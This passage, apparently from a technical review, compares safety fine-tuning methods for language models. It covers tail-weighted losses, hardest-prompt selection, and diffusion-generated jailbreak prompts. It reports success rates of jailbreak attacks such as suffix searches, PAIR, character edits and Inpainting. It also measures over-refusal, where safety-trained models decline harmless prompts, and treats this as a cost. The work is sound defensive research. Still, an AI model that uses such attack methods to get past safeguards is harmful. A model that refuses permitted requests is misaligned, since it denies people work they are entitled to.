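| Character edit success | 48.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.5 |
| Wrapper with split search success | 25.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 6.0 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.5 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
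| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.9 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.3 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 55.3 |

The four rules are indistinguishable against AdvTok, since top-k's 0.5% attack success rate represents a single request. The differences elsewhere are larger. Wolf and colleagues note that top-k was not the best of the four in any row of their full comparison. RU CVaR had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in five of eight tests, and chi-square weights preserved the most benchmark accuracy. All four rules noticeably weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.

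Each rule had only one training run, so it is hard to know how much of the differences comes from the rules. All the figures in a column come from the same model, so one unlucky run could put top-k behind in every row. On OLMo-2-7B, refusal of safe prompts varied by a factor of two to three between seeds of the same method, about as much as the range from 8% to 19% here. The order of the rules also depends on how the model chooses its replies. When the researchers sampled replies at random, the model trained with RU CVaR refused 21.1% of the safe prompts, the highest rate for any rule.

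The gap under character edits, from 3% to 18.5%, is too large to come from the choice of 200 test requests. But the chi-square rule did slightly worse than top-k on this test and exponential weights did much better, even though all three assign similar weights. So, at least for these three, variation between training runs seems a more likely explanation than the shape of the weighting. RU CVaR's shift of weight between prompts could be a real advantage, and a few more seeds would help settle this.

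The comparison on Llama-3.2-3B also has no equal-weight run, so it can suggest which tail-weighted loss to choose but can't show that any of them beats a plain average. OLMo-2-7B had an equal-weight run with the same KL loss, but the researchers report its success rate only for AdvTok, where there was almost nothing left to improve.

The protection against suffix searches may be specific to Llama. With the same training objective and top-k weights, the suffix search's success rate rose from 65.5% to 81.6% on OLMo-2-7B and from 46.5% to 73.5% on Gemma-3-4B. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because a person who checked 56 earlier replies that the judge model had classified as unsafe found that only 39 helped with a harmful request.

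### CVaR over random noise in image models

Applying CVaR to alterations of a single example comes from work on image classifiers, where an equal-weight comparison does exist. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) sought a compromise between training on random noise, which gives little protection, and adversarial training, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Their method draws random alterations of each image within the usual pixel limit, takes a few gradient steps to find the CVaR threshold for that image, and trains on the alterations with losses above it. It still takes a plain average across images.

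CVaR is used here for a different purpose, to relax adversarial training by averaging the loss over a tail of alterations instead of using only the worst one. The aim is a model that is right on most alterations of an image, such as 99% of them, and may fail on the rest. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training | Accuracy without alterations | Images right on at least 99% of random alterations | Accuracy under PGD |
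|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, equal weights | 94.21 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| Random noise, CVaR | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |

CVaR gained nine points over equal weights on the measure it was designed for, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it gave no protection against an actual attack. An ordinarily trained model labelled 91% of randomly altered images correctly but only 1% of attacked ones, so the alterations an attacker would find are extremely rare among random ones. Giving more weight to the worst of a few random alterations can't help if those few never include the kind an attacker would find. Successful token splits are much more common among random ones, since random splits succeeded more than half as often as the search did.

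A later test did not reproduce CVaR's gain over equal weights. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that developed WARDEN) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, the share of images classified correctly under at least 99% of random alterations was 92.6% with CVaR, 94.9% with equally weighted noise and 98.0% with PGD adversarial training. CVaR also had lower ordinary accuracy than equally weighted noise, at 89.9% against 94.2%.

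These shares are higher than those of Robey and colleagues partly because the benchmark leaves out images that the model mislabels even when they are unaltered. This favours adversarial training, which mislabels more unaltered images. Multiplying each share by the model's ordinary accuracy gives rough figures for all test images of 83% for CVaR, 89% for equally weighted noise and 82% for adversarial training. The different measure therefore explains most of CVaR's deficit against adversarial training, but equally weighted noise scores higher than CVaR on both measures.

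The CVaR model in the benchmark also showed a pattern like GAIRAT's. It classified 33% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack but none under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The model trained on PGD attacks did about equally well under both, at 49.5% and 49.2%. Gradient masking would explain the CVaR model's result, though Zhang and colleagues don't test for it. With 20 random alterations per image, CVaR training took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD adversarial training and 3 for training on equally weighted noise with one alteration per image.

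## Choosing the hardest prompts for safety fine-tuning

A developer can also emphasise hard examples by leaving the easy ones out of training, an extreme form of weighting that gives them a weight of zero. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) applies this to whole prompts and compares training on the hardest ones with training on a random selection. Fewer attacks succeeded after training on the hardest prompts when the training data also included harmless prompts, but the models refused more harmless requests. Most of the difference in successful attacks seems to come from a stronger general tendency to refuse.

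### Hard-example mining in object detection

The idea comes from computer vision. An object detector classifies regions of an image, nearly all of which are background. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector on a small set of background examples, added the detector's false alarms to the training set, and trained it again. Deep networks update after every small batch, so pausing to search for false alarms would slow training badly.

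Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, moved the search for hard examples inside the training step. Each step uses two images with about 4,000 candidate regions between them. The algorithm computes the loss on every region, removes heavily overlapping ones so that the same mistake doesn't count several times, and trains on the 128 regions with the highest losses. Apart from the removal of overlaps, this is the same as using the CVaR weights for the worst 3% of a batch.

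Easy regions have low losses and contribute little to the gradient anyway, so Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether selecting the hard ones was necessary. They also trained on 2,048 regions per step, with a higher learning rate. On a standard detection test scored out of 100, the usual sampling method reached 67.2, the larger batch 68.7 and the hardest 128 regions 69.9. Selecting the hardest regions also gave the lowest average loss over all the training regions, but took about 75% more time per step. The setting favoured hard selection, because every batch had thousands of nearly useless background regions and there was no attacker.

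### Scoring prompts by how often the model fails

Gupta and colleagues started with 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The model they wanted to train wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and three judge models classified every reply. A reply counted as harmful if at least two judges classified it that way, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its replies that were harmful.

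| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Never produced a harmful reply | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Sometimes did | 2,388 | 2,488 |
| Always did | 5 | 8 |

Most of the prompts that sometimes drew harmful replies did so rarely. On the 8B model, 741 of these 2,388 prompts had a difficulty below 5%, and only 115 reached 80%. Going by the published distribution, the hardest half (1,194 prompts, or about a quarter of the original sample) produced roughly nine-tenths of harmful replies.

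Gupta and colleagues trained only on prompts that sometimes, but not always, drew unsafe replies from the model. For each one, they picked one of the model's own safe replies at random to imitate, so they needed no replies from people or from a stronger model. They dropped the prompts that always drew unsafe replies because these had no safe reply to imitate. A prompt's chance of selection rises with its difficulty and then falls to zero for the very hardest, much as it would with DORO's trimming.

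Five prompts out of 5,000 is a small loss, but an attacker would value those five most. The model would probably answer some of them safely on occasion. A prompt that gets a safe reply 3% of the time still has a 14% chance of producing 64 harmful replies in a row. Among the easy prompts, one that gets a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 53% chance of getting none in 64 attempts.

The score also depends on the judges. If two of them wrongly flag harmless replies to a prompt, that prompt goes near the top of the list.

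### Five training sets

Gupta and colleagues built five training sets for each model:

- Hard, the prompts that sometimes failed, in order from hardest to easiest;
- Random, the same prompts in random order;
- Control, the same number of ordinary harmless prompts;
- Hard-Mixed, which alternates the Hard prompts with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, for example because they use role-play;
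- Random-Mixed, which does the same with the Random prompts.

The reported results come from halfway through each set. By then a Hard model had seen only the hardest half of the prompts, and a Random model had seen a random half. The 8B model had failed at least 6 times in 64 on every prompt in the hardest half.

Each prompt had the same target reply in every set, but the sets differed in the order of prompts as well as the choice of prompts. The Hard models saw the hardest prompts first, when the learning rate was near its highest, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the choice of prompts.

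The Random set is also skewed towards harder prompts, because it leaves out the 2,607 prompts that never failed. Based on the published distribution, average difficulty is about 10% in the full sample, 21% in the random half and 38% in the hardest half. The study therefore compares strong selection with moderate selection. None of the five sets is a uniform random sample of the 5,000 prompts, so the results can't show whether selection beats uniform averaging.

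The weights for training on the hardest half have a KL divergence of log(5,000/1,194), or about 1.4, from equal weights on all 5,000 prompts. That is close to the 1.6 for Liu and colleagues' hardest images. Training on the hardest half didn't cause the collapse that they saw, perhaps because these models had already been through safety training.

### The hardest half against a random half

The table's results are percentages. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak's test prompts. "Attack-like" prompts are harmless prompts from the same collection that resemble jailbreaks, and "plain" prompts are ordinary harmless ones.

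| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: attack-like refused | 8B: plain refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: attack-like refused | 3B: plain refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
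| Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

When the training data included no harmless prompts, the hardest half and the random half protected the models about equally well against attacks, but both made them refuse most harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. On two test sets of such prompts, refusal rose to 74–84% on the 8B model and 90–94% on the 3B model. The Control set raised refusal by at most 10 points, so the harmful training prompts were responsible, not fine-tuning in general. WARDEN similarly made Zephyr-7B answer fewer harmless prompts.

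Mixing in attack-like harmless prompts reduced the damage considerably. With these prompts included, training on the hardest half left fewer successful attacks on both models than the other selection did, but the refusal rate on attack-like harmless prompts was also 19 points higher for the 8B model and 14 points higher for the 3B model.

On WildGuardMix, a second collection of jailbreaks, the mixed sets did little to make the 8B model safer. Attack success was 3.2% before training, 2.9% with Hard-Mixed and 4.4% with Random-Mixed. These rates contradict the paper's statement that attack success stayed well below its original level on all three safety tests. The Random-Mixed model was slightly less safe than the original on this test, and it also refused twice as many harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

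Each training set had only one run per model. Results could vary substantially between runs, since the 3B Control model's attack success on WildJailbreak was 11.8% at one checkpoint and 15.7% at a later one, even though it trained on no harmful prompts. But Hard-Mixed beat Random-Mixed against the jailbreaks in both collections on both models, so its safety advantage is probably real.

### Better discrimination or more refusal?

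A model can become safer by getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or just by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, F the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

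$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The first number, d′, measures how well the model's refusals distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and is zero when the model refuses both equally often. The second, c, measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

These formulas also apply to the results of the hardness study if H is one minus the attack success rate. This slightly overstates H, because it counts every safe reply to a harmful prompt as a refusal. The table uses the WildJailbreak figures, with F as the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

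| Training | 8B: d′ | 8B: c | 3B: d′ | 3B: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | −0.22 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Control | 1.59 | −0.34 | 2.12 | −0.13 |
| Hard | 1.05 | −1.51 | 1.01 | −1.79 |
| Random | 1.07 | −1.33 | 1.00 | −1.87 |
| Hard-Mixed | 1.66 | −0.81 | 1.41 | −1.12 |
| Random-Mixed | 1.94 | −0.44 | 1.43 | −0.78 |

None of the four sets with harmful prompts improved discrimination on either model. Training on harmful prompts alone cut d′ by about half, and mixing reversed some or all of that drop. Hard-Mixed has a lower c than Random-Mixed on both models, but not a higher d′. On WildGuardMix, too, Random-Mixed has a slightly higher d′ on both models (1.96 against 1.87, and 1.66 against 1.50). These gaps could be noise, since the Control set alone moved d′ by 0.2 to 0.4, but the results show no sign that choosing the hardest prompts taught the models to tell harmful requests from harmless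 ones.

If the 8B Random-Mixed model kept its d′ of 1.94 but raised its refusal rate on attack-like harmless prompts to 49%, matching Hard-Mixed, the formulas predict an attack success rate of about 2.8%, compared with the 5.1% measured for Hard-Mixed. This prediction assumes normal distributions with equal variance, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half teaches finer distinctions because it includes easier prompts. A simpler explanation is that the hardest half gives a stronger training signal. Under the log loss, each prompt initially changes the model roughly in proportion to its difficulty score. The hardest half has an average score of 38% and the random half 21%, so over the same number of steps, the hardest half initially changes the model nearly twice as much. A fairer test would be to train on the random half until the model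 refused as many harmless prompts as the model trained on the hardest half, and then compare attack success.

A developer who only wants more refusal may not need fine-tuning. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Changing the system prompt affected c much more than d′. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, a difference a little under half the shift in c that Hard-Mixed training caused on the 8B model.

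### Harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to the harmless material in harmful training prompts, such as "Can you help me" or a request to make a video. The model learns to associate this material with refusal, along with the harmful content. The researchers had a language model rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep the rest. A Llama-3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts. After fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them, and it refused 96% of much looser paraphrases.

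Their remedy is to train on the rewritten prompts, paired with helpful answers. After training on 248 of these prompts, the model refused 59% of the harmless prompts in a difficult over-refusal test. After training on about 22,000 general instructions instead, it refused nearly 100%. However, the remedy also raised attack success on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%. The difference in refusal rates supports using attack-like harmless prompts in the mixed sets, since plain ones would share less with the jailbreaks.

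Closely matched pairs can improve discrimination itself. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. They then added about 5,000 harmless training prompts, each on the same topic as a harmful one but with a different intent. On new pairs, the model refused 4.2% of the harmless prompts, down from 32.9%, and 87.7% of the harmful ones, down from 91.9%. By the formulas above, d′ rose from 1.8 to 2.9. This gain is far larger than any difference between the hard and random selections, but it may be smaller on prompts from other sources, because the same process generated the training and test pairs.

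### Recovering prompts without a safe reply

López-Ávila and colleagues also studied prompts for which a model fails to write its own safe reply. They instructed the model to refuse and let it try once per prompt. It failed on 8,009 prompts, or 19.9% of the pool. The usual procedure would silently discard these prompts. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 without a refusal. A quicker alternative, "grafting", pairs each failed prompt with a neutral refusal that the model wrote for another prompt.

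The paper doesn't claim that recovering these prompts made the final model better, and recovering them can increase over-refusal. When the training data included harmless prompts with answers from another model, the refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% without the recovered prompts and 25.2% with prompts recovered by grafting. When Qwen3-8B had written the harmless answers itself, the rates were 5.2% and 4.4%, so the better harmless data eliminated the increase.

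*DT-Guard* selects training examples for its safety classifier by running the classifier three times on each one. If the classifier is wrong every time, it is trained on the correct label with written-out reasoning. If it is right only sometimes, it is trained to prefer its own correct outputs to its incorrect ones. Examples it always gets right are skipped. This method keeps the hardest examples, so it depends on clean labels. With only three runs, an example that the classifier gets wrong 10% of the time also has a 73% chance of being skipped.

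### Changing the selection during training

The hardness scores come from the model before training, so a prompt stays in the hardest half even if the model learns to handle it after a few steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, update the scores as they go. One model writes jailbreaks and also learns to resist them. Jailbreaks that work go into a pool for later practice, and each has the priority

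$$(1-r)+k\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m+1}}$$

where r is the model's latest safety reward on that jailbreak, from 0 to 1, m is the number of times it has come up for practice, N is the size of the pool, and k is a setting. The first term favours hard cases and the second favours neglected ones. With k = 1 and 100 jailbreaks in the pool, one that has never come up and has a reward of 0.4 gets a priority of 2.7, while a complete failure that has come up nine times gets 1.7. Once the reward passes a threshold, the jailbreak leaves the pool.

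Wang and colleagues argue that uniform sampling would neglect rare but dangerous failures. Across six attacks, adding the priority rule cut average attack success from about 4% to 2% on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, but made almost no difference on Mistral3-8B (5.6% against 5.3%). They measured over-refusal only for the complete system, where it was about 25%, so the drop in attack success could again come partly from the models refusing more often overall.

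*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* takes the opposite approach and orders prompts from easy to hard. A prompt is hard if the untrained model's reply resembles the unsafe example reply more than the safe one. Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, and each stage gradually introduces its harder prompts. After each stage, the current model replaces the frozen reference model in the loss. Across three models with three runs each, the average rate of harmful replies was 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for ordinary shuffled training, and the average attack success rate was 20.9%, compared with 37.4%. The refusal rate on XSTest stayed at or near zero.

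Part of this gain could come from replacing the reference model, which lets training move the model further from where it started. But the order of prompts within stages mattered too. On Qwen3-8B, a version that replaced the reference but shuffled the prompts within each stage gave harmful replies to 36.4% of requests in one benchmark, compared with 9.7% for the full method. The main comparison doesn't include hardest-first order, which the Hard sets used.

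## When the dangerous prompts are missing from the training set

Most of the methods so far start from a fixed set of harmful prompts and determine how much each one should count. Hu and colleagues think the larger problem is that the set leaves out dangerous prompts. A model that refuses a harmful request with an elaborate machine-made suffix may still answer the same request when it is put in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Such prompts are ordinary text, and the model fails on them because its training set had nothing similar.

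Distributional adversarial training (DAT) addresses this problem by sampling new prompts, and it still averages the losses equally. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack worked on 36% of requests after DAT, compared with 88% after CAT. But most of that improvement is against a single kind of attack.

### Empirical and population risk

Let P be the distribution of prompts and replies that the model could face. The quantity a developer wants to lower is the population robust risk, the expected loss under attack on an example drawn from P:

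$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In practice, the developer can only lower the empirical robust risk, the usual plain average over n collected examples.

Training can go wrong because the attack misses the worst alteration of an example, or because the n examples represent P badly. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on the first problem and neglected the second. They expect the second to be serious for language models, because a small dataset can't cover the variety of natural language and robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

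### Why reweighting can't add a missing prompt

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares a model for data that differ from the training set, but with the usual divergences it can't give weight to prompt types that the training set lacks. Let uⱼ be the share of prompt type j in the training set and qⱼ its share under the worst-case weights. The KL and chi-square divergences both depend on the ratio qⱼ/uⱼ. If a type is absent from the training set, uⱼ is zero, and giving that type any weight makes both divergences infinite, which no finite radius permits. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, describe this as a well-known shortcoming of KL-based sets, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same restriction for both divergences. CVaR has it too, because it only caps the weights of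 observed examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limit for WARDEN.

Some divergences do allow weight to move to inputs outside the training set. Gao and Kleywegt give the example of Burg entropy, which swaps q and u in the KL formula. At a radius of 0.1, it lets up to 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, of the weight move to such inputs. But this limit is the same however extreme the inputs are, so the worst case puts the full 9.5% on the input with the highest possible loss, which doesn't help much in deciding what to train on.

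Training can still affect a type of prompt that is missing from the training set, and so has zero weight, because models generalise. CAT, for example, trains only on altered embeddings but also reduces the success of typed suffixes. Extra weight on a hard prompt could therefore help with similar prompts outside the training set, but the objective doesn't ensure this.

### A failure type with a frequency of one in 1,000

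Suppose one harmful prompt in 1,000 is of a type the model fails on, and a developer collects 500 prompts at random. The chance that none of them is of this type is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If none is, every weighting rule gives the type zero weight.

If exactly one of the 500 prompts in the sample is dangerous, KL reweighting over the whole sample with a radius of 0.1 can raise that prompt's weight from 0.2% to about 4.6%.

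Collecting more prompts makes a rare dangerous type more likely to appear in the training set, but doesn't change its average share of the data. With 3,000 prompts, the chance of missing a type that makes up one in 1,000 falls to 5%. Once the type appears, reweighting makes it count for more in the training loss.

A developer can also favour prompts that break the model when sampling. If a dangerous type makes up one in 50 of those prompts, a sample of 500 of them would miss it only about once in 24,000 tries. DAT relies on this kind of sampling.

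### Sampling prompts from harmful replies

An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt. DAT needs the reverse, a range of prompts that could have led to a given harmful reply. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage and so can write the prompt when the reply is fixed. The procedure

1. takes the 100 harmful requests in HarmBench's training set, each with the opening of a compliant reply;
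2. has the diffusion model LLaDA-8B write 1,000 prompts for each reply;
3. tries every prompt on the model to be trained, has a judge model score the answers for harm, and keeps the 16 most effective prompts per request, or 1,600 in all;
4. runs the CAT embedding attack on each of these prompts during training;
5. minimises the plain average of the CAT losses, plus a penalty on changes to the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations.

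Prompts written this way seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share. Hu and colleagues sampled them against Llama3-8B and tried them on five other models. The prompts were more varied than suffixes or random edits found against Llama3-8B, and they worked more often on the other models.

Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical justification. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M, and the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a harmful reply differs from the true one by at most ε on average, in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Then the population risk and the risk under the diffusion model differ by at most 2Mε. If M is 5 and ε is 0.2, the difference is at most 2.

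Nobody has measured ε, however, and the theorem leaves out parts of the method. It compares two expectations, while training uses 1,600 samples. It assumes the prompts come straight from the diffusion model, but DAT keeps only the most effective 1.6%. The harmful replies still come from 100 requests, so DAT adds new ways of asking for the same things rather than new kinds of harm.

### Results on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B

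The tests ran five attacks on 100 requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. Four are in the table: a suffix search (GCG), PAIR, random edits to spelling and capitalisation, and prompts from the diffusion method, which Hu and colleagues call Inpainting. The fifth repeats the bare request 1,000 times. The last two columns show the share of requests that at least one attack broke and the share of XSTest prompts answered. All figures are percentages.

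| Model and training | Suffix search | PAIR | Random edits | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT variant | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-8B, new prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
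| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT variant | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama3-8B, DAT and CAT answered the same share of XSTest prompts, so extra refusal doesn't explain the gain. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT's share was 8 points lower than CAT's, and DAT trained with 40 attack steps instead of 20, so that comparison is harder to interpret. When Hu and colleagues varied the penalty and the number of attack steps on Llama3-8B, DAT resisted Inpainting better than CAT or MixAT at each level of XSTest compliance. The evidence for WARDEN and for training on the hardest prompts lacks this kind of check.

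On Llama3-8B, nearly all of DAT's advantage over CAT is against Inpainting, the same method that generated DAT's training prompts. The requests used in training and evaluation were different, but the prompts were probably similar in style. Against the suffix search, DAT did slightly worse than CAT.

The Inpainting figures also need careful interpretation, because the attack tries 1,024 prompts and counts a request as broken if any of them works. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, CAT's 88% rate would require only a 0.2% chance per prompt, and DAT's 32% rate would require 0.04%. So the CAT model may fail quite rarely on any one attempt, and DAT may have made failures about five times rarer.

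### New prompts, stronger attacks and harder prompts

Training on new prompts without the embedding attack (the row "new prompts only") cut Inpainting's success from 98% to 23%, but random edits still worked on 88% of requests. CAT resisted random edits better but remained vulnerable to Inpainting. With either method alone, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests, and combining them lowered this to 36%. This is good evidence that new prompts and local attacks fix different failures.

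Another experiment varied the number of new prompts per request. Inpainting's success fell from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16, while XSTest compliance stayed near 40%. Wolf and colleagues found that different token splits of the same prompts were no substitute for different prompts.

The effectiveness of the prompts also matters. Hu and colleagues also trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts for each request, and compared the models at equal compliance. Inpainting succeeded on 61% of requests after this training, compared with 22% after training on the 16 most effective prompts. Training on even a single effective prompt per request worked a little better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

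Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training prompts have to come from the part of natural language that tends to produce harmful replies. It also supports choosing hard examples, since the filter keeps the prompts on which the untrained model fails most severely. But they compared the best prompts with the worst rather than with a random selection, so the benefit over random sampling is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

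### A retest with a stronger PAIR attack

Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released DAT models on the same 100 requests. Inpainting succeeded on only 11% of requests for Qwen2.5-14B and 15% for Llama3-8B. But PAIR succeeded on 35% and 38%, whereas Hu and colleagues had measured 0% and 8%. At least one attack worked on 44% of requests for Qwen and 47% for Llama.

The retest evidently used a stronger version of PAIR, which broke the undefended models on 92% and 70% of requests instead of 45% and 30%. DAT still did better than a released model with latent adversarial training, which PAIR broke on 56% of requests and Inpainting on 92%. But PAIR also writes fluent prompts, which DAT is supposed to cover, so the diffusion model's samples apparently miss many of the rewrites that another language model finds when it can keep revising its attempts.

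### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

Wasserstein DRO is another way to reach inputs outside the training set. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance you have to move probability to turn one into the other. Moving probability from a training example to a new input adds a finite amount to this total, which grows with the distance between them. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) treats this as a key difference from KL-based sets, since the worst-case distribution puts probability on inputs outside the sample.

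Gao and Kleywegt use a washed-out photograph to show why distance matters. They compare its distribution of grey shades with those of the true image and of a version so dark that little is visible. By KL divergence, the dark version is closer to the washed-out photograph (2.33) than the true image is (5.05), because KL compares each shade separately and ignores that neighbouring shades look alike. By Wasserstein distance, the true image is much closer (30.7 against 84.0).

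The connection with adversarial training is surprisingly direct. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed radius with a penalty γ on the Wasserstein distance W. If c is the cost of moving an input and P̂ is the training distribution, then

$$\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]-\gamma\,W(Q,\hat P)\Big\}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x}\Big\{\ell(x)-\gamma\,c(x,x_i)\Big\}$$

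The right-hand side averages over attacks on individual examples. It penalizes distance, whereas ordinary adversarial training sets a fixed limit on it. Every example keeps a weight of 1/n, while KL reweighting leaves the examples unchanged and adjusts their weights.

Wasserstein DRO can still move some examples further than others. If the transport cost is the squared distance and the loss rises linearly, an example whose loss rises twice as steeply moves twice as far. Gao and Kleywegt show that when a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which each example moves to a single new place, except that one example may split between two.

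Sinha and colleagues describe the result as robustness "in a sense" to unseen data, but their guarantees hold only for smooth losses and a penalty high enough to keep the moves small. A translated request has different tokens and often a different length, so it may be far from the original in embedding space even though an attacker can write it easily.

Longer moves don't seem to solve this. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, CAT and DAT limited the number of steps in the embedding attack but put no practical limit on its size, and Inpainting still broke the CAT model on 88% of requests. A Wasserstein method for missing prompts would need a distance that treats rewordings as close to the original, and a search that can find them. It would then look a lot like MixAT's paraphrasing or DAT's sampling.

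### Combining new prompts with unequal weights

DAT combines the two remedies to some extent, since its filter gives zero weight to 984 of every 1,000 sampled prompts. But it scores the prompts only once, before training, and then weights the remaining ones equally. Wang and colleagues' method, which uses self-written jailbreaks, comes closer to combining the remedies fully because it keeps producing new jailbreaks and trains most on those that still work.

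Akhondzadeh and colleagues also generate new attacks against the current model in every round. They keep only the successful ones, up to 16 for each combination of request and attack, so a request contributes no prompts if every attack on it fails but can contribute dozens if several work. With their method, at least one attack worked on 14% of requests to Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 44% for DAT, but the model answered only 31% of XSTest prompts, compared with 50% for DAT. Running two rounds of their method on top of DAT cut attack success to 1%, and the model answered 35% of XSTest prompts.

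These results don't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the method also replaces stock refusals with the model's own behaviour on the unaltered request. They also don't show protection against a kind of attack missing from training, since all but one of the attacks in the test also supplied training prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not correct failures their attacks never find.

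None of these studies applies KL or CVaR weights to newly sampled prompts and compares the result with a plain average. The experiment would be easy to set up, because DAT uses the CAT loss and WARDEN already works with CAT. It would need four models, one for each combination of old or new prompts and equal or KL weights, compared at the same rate of over-refusal. It would also need larger batches than DAT's, which have eight examples, about half of them ordinary conversations. With only about four harmful prompts in a batch, no prompt could receive more than about four times the weight it has in a plain average.
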